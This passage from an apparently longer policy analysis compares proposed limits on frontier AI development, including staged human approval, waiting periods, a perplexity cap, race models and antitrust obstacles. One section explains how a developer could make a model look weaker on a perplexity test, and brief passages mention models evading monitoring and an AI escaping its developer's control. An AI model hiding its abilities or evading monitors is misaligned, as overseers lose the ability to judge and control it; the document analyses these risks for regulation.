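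An inspector can count approvals but can't easily tell whether the reviewers were paying attention. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, only 13.6% of testers rejected a clearly dangerous command. Two reviewers who each had that chance of catching a mistake, and whose errors were unrelated, would together catch about 25% of mistakes. A rule could require that reviewers' attention be measured by planting deliberate mistakes, as Anthropic did, and set a minimum share that reviewers must catch.

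Utah has tried a rule that reduces human approval in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

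The stages are easy to verify, and the company can't skip one because a customer is in a hurry. But the number of patients measures how much experience people have with the system, and only indirectly how safe it is. Even if physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without one, the upper bound would be about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every serious mistake.

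These stages apply to only one pilot. If Utah applied them to every company that prescribes with AI, none could win business by removing its physicians early. A large company would still finish the stages faster than a small one. A company with 100 patients a day would finish the first stage in a day and the second in four more, which might be too soon to learn about delayed side effects. A common rule could require a minimum time as well as a number of patients, and make each stage depend on the error rate.

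### Amodei's five principles

Prescriptions come one at a time, but the decision to train a more powerful model can affect everything that the model later does. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His November essay turned this into five principles for a US law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

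- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outside testers would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- After finishing a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.
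- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

The first three would mostly produce information and judgements, while the waiting period and the thresholds could become numbers common to all firms. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He rejects the view that liability alone is enough, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses that passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In the two-firm game, even full liability does not stop the race when a firm loses very little from an accident, which supports Amodei on this point.

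By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for independent tests before release and a single body to set standards, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Anthropic's Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, like the one that regulates US aviation.

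### How a waiting period could work

Elapsed time is probably the closest thing AI has to a public price. Everyone counts days the same way, and no developer can make them pass faster. An official could enforce a 90-day wait set by law without first judging how dangerous a model was. The hard part is deciding when the wait starts, which models it applies to and what developers may not do during it.

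Anthropic starts its own waiting period when training ends. If a law did the same, a developer could keep training a nearly finished model for a few more weeks and use it for research before the wait began. The law would also have to cover unfinished versions, at least once they were good enough to help build a successor.

The phrase "significantly more capable" leaves another loophole. Suppose the law applied to any model that scored at least 5 points more than the one before it on some agreed test. A developer could release three models, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 12 points without waiting. Price bands can miss gradual falls in the same way. The law could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that had gone through a wait. The second model would then be 8 points ahead and would have to wait.

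Using a model to improve the next one is harder to define. Lorica asks whether the definition includes an AI agent that improves the software used for training, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Anthropic lets its new models do safety and security work during the wait. This makes sense, but some of that work also speeds up other research. For example, an agent that finds errors in training code might make the next model both safer and more capable.

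Supervisors would also need a record to check. A company's computer logs could show which models its researchers used and for what, and evaluators inside the company could inspect those logs. This would be more intrusive than comparing trades with a price band, and the company would control the logs. But it could be practical, because there are few frontier developers and each finishes only a few major models a year.

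Finally, a ninety-day wait could pass without anyone testing the model. Lorica is doubtful about proposals that would require three to nine months of public use before a model may work on its successors, because ordinary use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a company's research tools. He prefers short delays for completing safety tests. A law could set a minimum wait and extend it until the testers have finished. Waiting for the testers would bring back some discretion, but the developer could not use it to shorten the minimum wait.

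### OpenAI's limit and its yardstick

Amodei's fifth principle needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI has suggested one. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would agree on the limits and would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before each step up. The limits would be "evolving", which Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because a requirement to prove safety before each step could stop a developer, though only if someone else judged the proof.

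The proposed yardstick is perplexity. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers then test it on text that it has not seen. If it gives the correct tokens in that text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

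log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's pretraining loss, which is the figure developers usually report. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. At 50%, its perplexity is 2, so a lower number means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), which corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 2.7.

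Perplexity has advantages as a limit. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it is a single number and has remained a useful measure of progress while many tests have become too easy. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

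OpenAI also published its own figures, even though they would show rivals where it stood. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures. This is a small example of how firms in an assurance game might build trust.

### What perplexity misses

Kaplan's first objection is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, not what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports his comparison of several OpenAI models on an index of general ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

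*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but differed little from it in perplexity. So a cap on perplexity set slightly below GPT-4's level in 2023 might not have restricted most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Such a cap would matter more now, because perplexity has improved sharply since GPT-5.3.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how much a cap could slow progress. It uses the perplexity and release dates of 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to predict their scores on an index that combines many tests. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (plausibly 35% to 75%) did not depend on better perplexity. If this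 also holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve their rate of progress.

That estimate covers a period without a cap. Under a cap, developers would put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict, and progress at fixed perplexity would probably speed up.

Kaplan objects that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which fits Revesz's point that a common standard can move competition elsewhere. Kaplan thinks this shift would make competition more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can make a model behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

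### How a developer could look weaker than it is

Developers normally want high scores, but under a cap they would want their models to seem less capable. Kaplan argues that they could raise a model's perplexity while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that can never produce the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero.

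An auditor would notice a missing letter, but a developer could do something subtler. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, so its perplexity is 2. The developer then trains it to give a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to one rare token, which makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens in the text. The model's perplexity rises to about 2.5, even though it predicts every other token as well as before.

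Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and run extra training to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating, for instance when a company changes its training objective or the way it divides text into tokens. Differences in how companies divide text also make honest scores hard to compare, although a neutral tester could reduce this problem by using the same new texts for everyone and adjusting for the tokens. Ivanov did this for open-weight models and got similar results with computer code, web pages and other text.

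A cap could also create a later risk, because researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their companies could not fully use. If the cap rose or a company broke it, these methods could all come into use at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict this research too. They still favour a perplexity cap, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would gain time and could lead to a better standard. Pachocki's proposal does not name a third party to judge compliance.

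Besides perplexity, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests further measures, such as how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. A rule with several limits would be harder to write, because each measure needs its own threshold, but also harder to cheat, since hiding one ability would not help if the model exceeded another limit.

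For released models, customers provide a partial check on official test results. A company that wants to sell a model has to show buyers what it can do, and a regulator could compare those demonstrations with the results. The opposing interests of buyers and sellers help keep prices accurate in a somewhat similar way. But a waiting period would cover models that a company uses only for its own research, which have no customers to provide this check.

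### The proposals compared with a price band

No AI rule in the table fully has all four features. The waiting period comes closest, because its number would be public and hard to manipulate, but it depends on definitions that nobody has yet written into law. The state laws lack a common number, although Illinois is creating auditors who could check one if lawmakers added it.

| Rule or proposal | Same public number | Mechanical trigger | Whom it covers | What outsiders can check |
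|---|---|---|---|---|
| US price band | Yes | Yes | Almost all trading venues | Every trade |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No, each developer sets its own thresholds | No | Large frontier developers | Published frameworks, with audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| White House accord | No | No | Companies that choose to sign | Whatever the external audits reveal |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote identification, which needs two people | Only for remote identification | High-risk systems in the EU | Whether people approved, but not how carefully |
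| Utah pilot | Yes, 100 and 500 patients | Yes | One company's system | The number of patients and the physicians' reviews |
| Amodei's waiting period | Yes, perhaps 60 to 90 days | Partly, since someone must decide which models count | Companies at or near the frontier | Computer logs, if evaluators have access |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Possible, but he has not set one | Partly, since someone must judge the safeguards | Companies at or near the frontier | Test results, if the developer hides nothing |
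| OpenAI's perplexity limit | Possible, with a shared set of texts | Yes for reaching the limit, no for raising it | Developers that adopt it | The score, if auditors can inspect the training |
| Kaplan's wider set of measures | Possible, but he has not set the values | Partly, since some measures need interpretation | Developers that adopt it | Test results and research records, if auditors have access |

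## Rivals outside the rule and the people who write it

Even a well-designed limit on AI has to cover the companies that matter, and someone has to write it and catch companies that break it. Critics have objected to common limits on all three points.

### When a rule misses one rival

In the two-firm game, a tight firm beside a loose rival earns 1 instead of 10. With accident costs of 2, a law that binds only one firm leaves it in that position, earning less than the 5 it would earn with no law.

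Partial coverage does less damage when accidents cost more. At a cost of 5, the firms are in an assurance game, so the unbound firm will be cautious if it knows its rival will be, and the law guarantees that. A gap in coverage therefore matters most when the unbound firm expects accidents to cost it little, perhaps because its government shields it from lawsuits or because it thinks the danger is exaggerated.

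A country can close part of the gap by requiring foreign firms to follow the rule if they want to sell there, as the EU's AI Act does. Suppose accidents cost 2 and the unbound firm must give up its sales in the covered market if it loosens its limits. If half of its earnings come from that market, it loses 5 there, gains 2 elsewhere and pays 2 for accidents, so it ends up with 5 instead of 10. If only a tenth come from there, it ends up with 10.6, so it still gains by loosening. Loosening stops being profitable once the covered market provides one seventh of its earnings.

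This assumes the rule covers how a company develops its models. If it covers only how a product behaves, a company can sell a cautious version in the strict market and a looser one everywhere else.

### Open-weight models and looser jurisdictions

Control over market access does little to restrict open-weight models. Anyone can download one, run it privately and train it further, which may remove its safeguards. A law can still require tests before a domestic developer publishes a model, and it can apply to cloud companies that run such models for customers. But it is hard to enforce against a foreign developer that gives its models away and sells nothing in the country.

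A developer might also move its training to a country with looser rules, as futures traders moved from Osaka to Singapore. Moving a data centre is much harder than redirecting an order, though, and a market-access rule would still apply to a model trained abroad. Relocation is probably a more serious threat for new data centres, since a company can choose where to build them.

### How much delay a lead allows

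The most common objection to slowing American AI companies is that Chinese ones would catch up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, was among those who made this argument on 12 September. The heads of Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind had all endorsed a slower pace that day.

Anthropic's Amodei accepts part of the objection. In the essay that started the day's events, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, because beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. In the earlier example, a 90-day waiting period put a company 45 days behind a rival that did not wait. If American companies led by 180 days, four such waits would use up the whole lead.

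Export controls on advanced chips could make the budget larger. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid helping China catch up. Amodei therefore pairs international talks with "holding the line on export controls". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI, according to Parekh. Both men have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that want them.

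An agreement with China would reduce the need for a lead. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

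The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

These statements fall well short of a common limit, because they contain nothing an inspector could measure. The incident channel may be more useful than the promises, because each side can use it to learn about the other, and a shared record of accidents could persuade both governments that accidents do serious damage. The two countries do share some risks, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control and spreads across the internet regardless of borders.

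### Would looser rules make a country safer?

Some officials and companies conclude from rivalry with China that a country should remove rules so its companies can move faster. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

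Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both and calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". The article argues that it rests on three false promises:

- Deregulation will produce a lasting lead. In fact, AI abilities spread quickly, and the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- Fewer rules mean faster innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and cites research on environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
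- A faster country is a safer one. Abiri argues that racing without safeguards instead makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely for everybody.

The first argument is a good reason not to give up safeguards for a few months' advantage, but it also weakens the case for slowing down alone. If leads disappear quickly, a country has little time to be cautious before others overtake it. Amodei's reply depends on a lead lasting, and Abiri's depends on the opposite. Which is right may depend on the kind of lead, since a rival can copy a published method far more easily than it can build a chip industry.

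The environmental evidence is less persuasive for waiting periods. A car factory can meet a pollution standard by adding equipment, but a waiting period is meant to slow a developer down, so good engineering can't remove the delay. Abiri's second argument applies better to testing and reporting rules.

### Cheating that rivals can't see

Even if a rule covers every competitor, one of them may break it in secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment in the model, each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Until a disaster happens, each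 firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

When the risk is low, both firms race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is moderate, each firm does what it expects the other to do. When the risk is high, constant racing is no longer worthwhile, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. These outcomes closely match the three versions of the two-firm game.

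Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as happens when a company uses a model internally before releasing it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the rival takes a year to notice, the firm that cheated ends up ahead by half a year of full-speed work.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. The firms discount future profits at 30% a year, safety advances at half the maximum speed, and the risk of disaster is the same however far AI has outrun safety. The model's formulas then give these results:

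| Yearly risk of disaster once AI outruns safety | Longest delay in noticing that still lets both firms hold back |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race even if they notice at once |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7.5% | About 2 years and 8 months |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Inspectors inside AI companies could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh mention METR's work as an example. But in this model, transparency alone achieves nothing when firms consider the risk low, and those firms would need a binding rule. Racing also remains possible with any delay, so inspection can allow restraint but not guarantee it.

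The firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about harm to the public, they would hold back more readily. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and China, though two governments may find it harder than two companies in the same country to place inspectors in each other's laboratories.

### How much a rule for everyone might gain

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates what a common rule could achieve in a hypothetical race between three AI labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety, and the lab's customers use the rest.

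A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three. Each lab therefore counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The model assumes that moving more slowly gives safety research time to reduce the danger of later, more powerful systems.

Gan takes two important numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the race lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

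| | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | Differs between labs | 57% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no cap on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

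A lab that slows down alone achieves only 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it bound all three labs. This supports the third premise, that common limits can do what a single firm's caution can't. But the rule that lowers the risk to 6% is close to a complete halt in research for almost six years. A 12-month delay is nearer to what politicians might accept, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

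These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend 50% on research, so the model assumes that labs race and can't show that real ones do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, which is a smaller gain but still a large one.

The model also shows that competition can shift to spending that a rule doesn't limit, as Revesz warned. If a rule makes every lab spend 25% on safety but doesn't limit research spending, the labs raise their research spending from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan likewise expects the White House accord to do little about speed, since it covers safety controls and audits but not the pace of development.

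If all three labs in the model immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies keep some research private and publish the rest late. Their publications also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, so the result is a weak argument for relying on today's open-weight releases.

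### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside AI companies with bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them. A bank that ignores them risks heavy fines. A company that invites its own evaluators can also ask them to leave.

Karpf also worries about evaluators' pay. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, somebody invested in the company may be paying them. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

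The objection applies well to the arrangement Anthropic began voluntarily, under which METR could publish its conclusions but not most of its best evidence. It applies less to Amodei's proposed law, which would make evaluators compulsory. Anthropic (2026) had already called for compulsory outside evaluators in a June policy framework. According to The Decoder, the framework would bar evaluators with financial ties to the developer, and would rate and assign them so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

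Legal powers alone would not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in one proposed framework for testing AI. A US government centre would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it. The developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so having fewer staff at the centre would weaken the rule.

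AI has one advantage over banking because it has so few frontier developers. The institute counts roughly five and suggests that government assessors might be faster than a new industry of private ones. Paying 20 assessors at each of five companies $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year. That is a small sum for a government, but the individual salaries would be hard to justify for civil servants.

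### Who gains from the rules

A rule can help the companies that ask for it by hurting their competitors. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose tests, audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. A company that already does this work would pay almost nothing extra.

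Sacks made this accusation in September, when he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape the rules to serve themselves. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that he thought fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

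His challenge is a poor test of sincerity, just as skating without a helmet doesn't show that a hockey player would vote against a helmet rule. Anthropic has since partly met the challenge anyway by delaying its next pretraining run and adopting a 14-day wait.

Critics on the left share the suspicion, though they want more regulation. Noah (2026) argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the country needs rules but shouldn't let Anthropic and OpenAI write them. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but objects that Anthropic, which is winning the race, wants the government to impose practices it already follows. Karpf would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for harm. In December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's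 proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Fixed costs threaten smaller companies most. Fudenberg and Koh note that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in start-ups, is among those warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Before the SEC banned naked access, several firms predicted similar harm to small brokers, but the ban may have helped some of those brokers.

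Lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 applies its publication rules only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. It adds that start-ups are among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. But an exempt company with a powerful model could attract customers by being less careful, so lawmakers might do better to base exemptions on what companies' models can do.

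In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs racing, 75% with three, and 81% with four. If this is even roughly right, a rule that protects the leading companies might reduce the danger because it keeps competitors out. The public would still face higher prices and fewer choices from the lost competition.

Examining a proposal's terms is more useful than examining its author's motives. Some of Amodei's terms would restrict Anthropic, such as letting the government block its models, while others would help it, such as tighter controls on chips for Chinese rivals. The stock exchanges wrote most of the price-band rules, but the SEC had to approve them after other firms had a chance to object. AI companies could likewise suggest limits, as long as someone else had the final say on the numbers.

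### Why the companies can't simply agree

US antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to set common limits among themselves. If three developers agree to delay their next models by 90 days, their customers must wait longer for a better product. A court might see the agreement as similar to three manufacturers agreeing to produce less.

A good motive is not necessarily a defence. Courts judge certain agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Greater safety may not count as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this case might prevent courts from weighing AI safety against lost competition.

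Nine days after the AI leaders endorsed a slower pace, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Public statements of support do not prove that the companies made an agreement, but the suit gives their lawyers reason to be cautious about making one. That month the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking AI companies to negotiate a joint framework for slowing down, with independent checks. The companies could hardly negotiate one without discussing limits that could expose them to antitrust claims.

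Earlier in the year, senators had tried to solve the problem by securing a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed that request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

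Most of the experts quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from the agencies that enforce it. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned agreement. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber represents businesses and chose the experts, but it says they came from across the political spectrum.

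An exemption would let companies make an agreement but would not force them to keep it. That could be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement would need penalties. Companies that could penalise each other for competing might also use that power to keep prices high.

A limit set by law largely avoids this problem, because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with each other. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation in advance to an exemption. Antitrust law therefore strengthens the case for government limits, at least if the government can set them quickly enough.

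### A floor or a ceiling

A legal minimum might lead stricter AI companies to lower their standards to match it, just as the common overnight price band gives Blue Ocean a reason to relax its own limit. A company's managers can also tell critics that the government considers the minimum safe enough.

But a minimum also reduces the disadvantage of going further. In the earlier example, a company that waits 60 days before using a new model falls 30 days behind a rival that doesn't wait. If the law makes everyone wait 45 days, the same company falls only 7.5 days behind. A company that was willing to lose 30 days should find it easier to accept losing 7.5. A minimum seems more likely to lower standards if companies were strict mainly to impress customers, who may stop noticing the difference once every company can advertise that it meets federal rules.

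Lawmakers must also decide whether states may set stricter rules than the federal government, as Amodei's plan would allow. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would require AI companies to take reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The draft would give the government a power that no existing state law provides, but states would find it harder to correct a weak federal rule.

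The case for a ceiling is that companies sell the same model nationwide, so if every state had a different rule, they might have to satisfy 50 sets of definitions. Small companies would find this hardest. CSIS observes that states and countries disagree on key definitions and on which companies to cover. One large state could also end up setting the rule for everyone, even though voters in other states had no say in it.

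The case for a federal floor is that states can act when Congress doesn't and can try different approaches, as CSIS says they already do. This variety also makes mistakes easier to detect, as it did when only some exchanges had widening price collars. A federal law that replaced the state laws with another general duty would remove that variety without giving companies a common number.

Whether federal law should override state law may depend on the rule. If one state requires a 60-day wait and another 90, a company can satisfy both by waiting 90 days, so a federal minimum can coexist with stricter state rules. States can also agree on a single form for safety reports without agreeing on what counts as safe. But if each state had its own signal for every developer to pause at once, companies wouldn't know which one to obey, so a common signal would probably need federal law to override the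 states.
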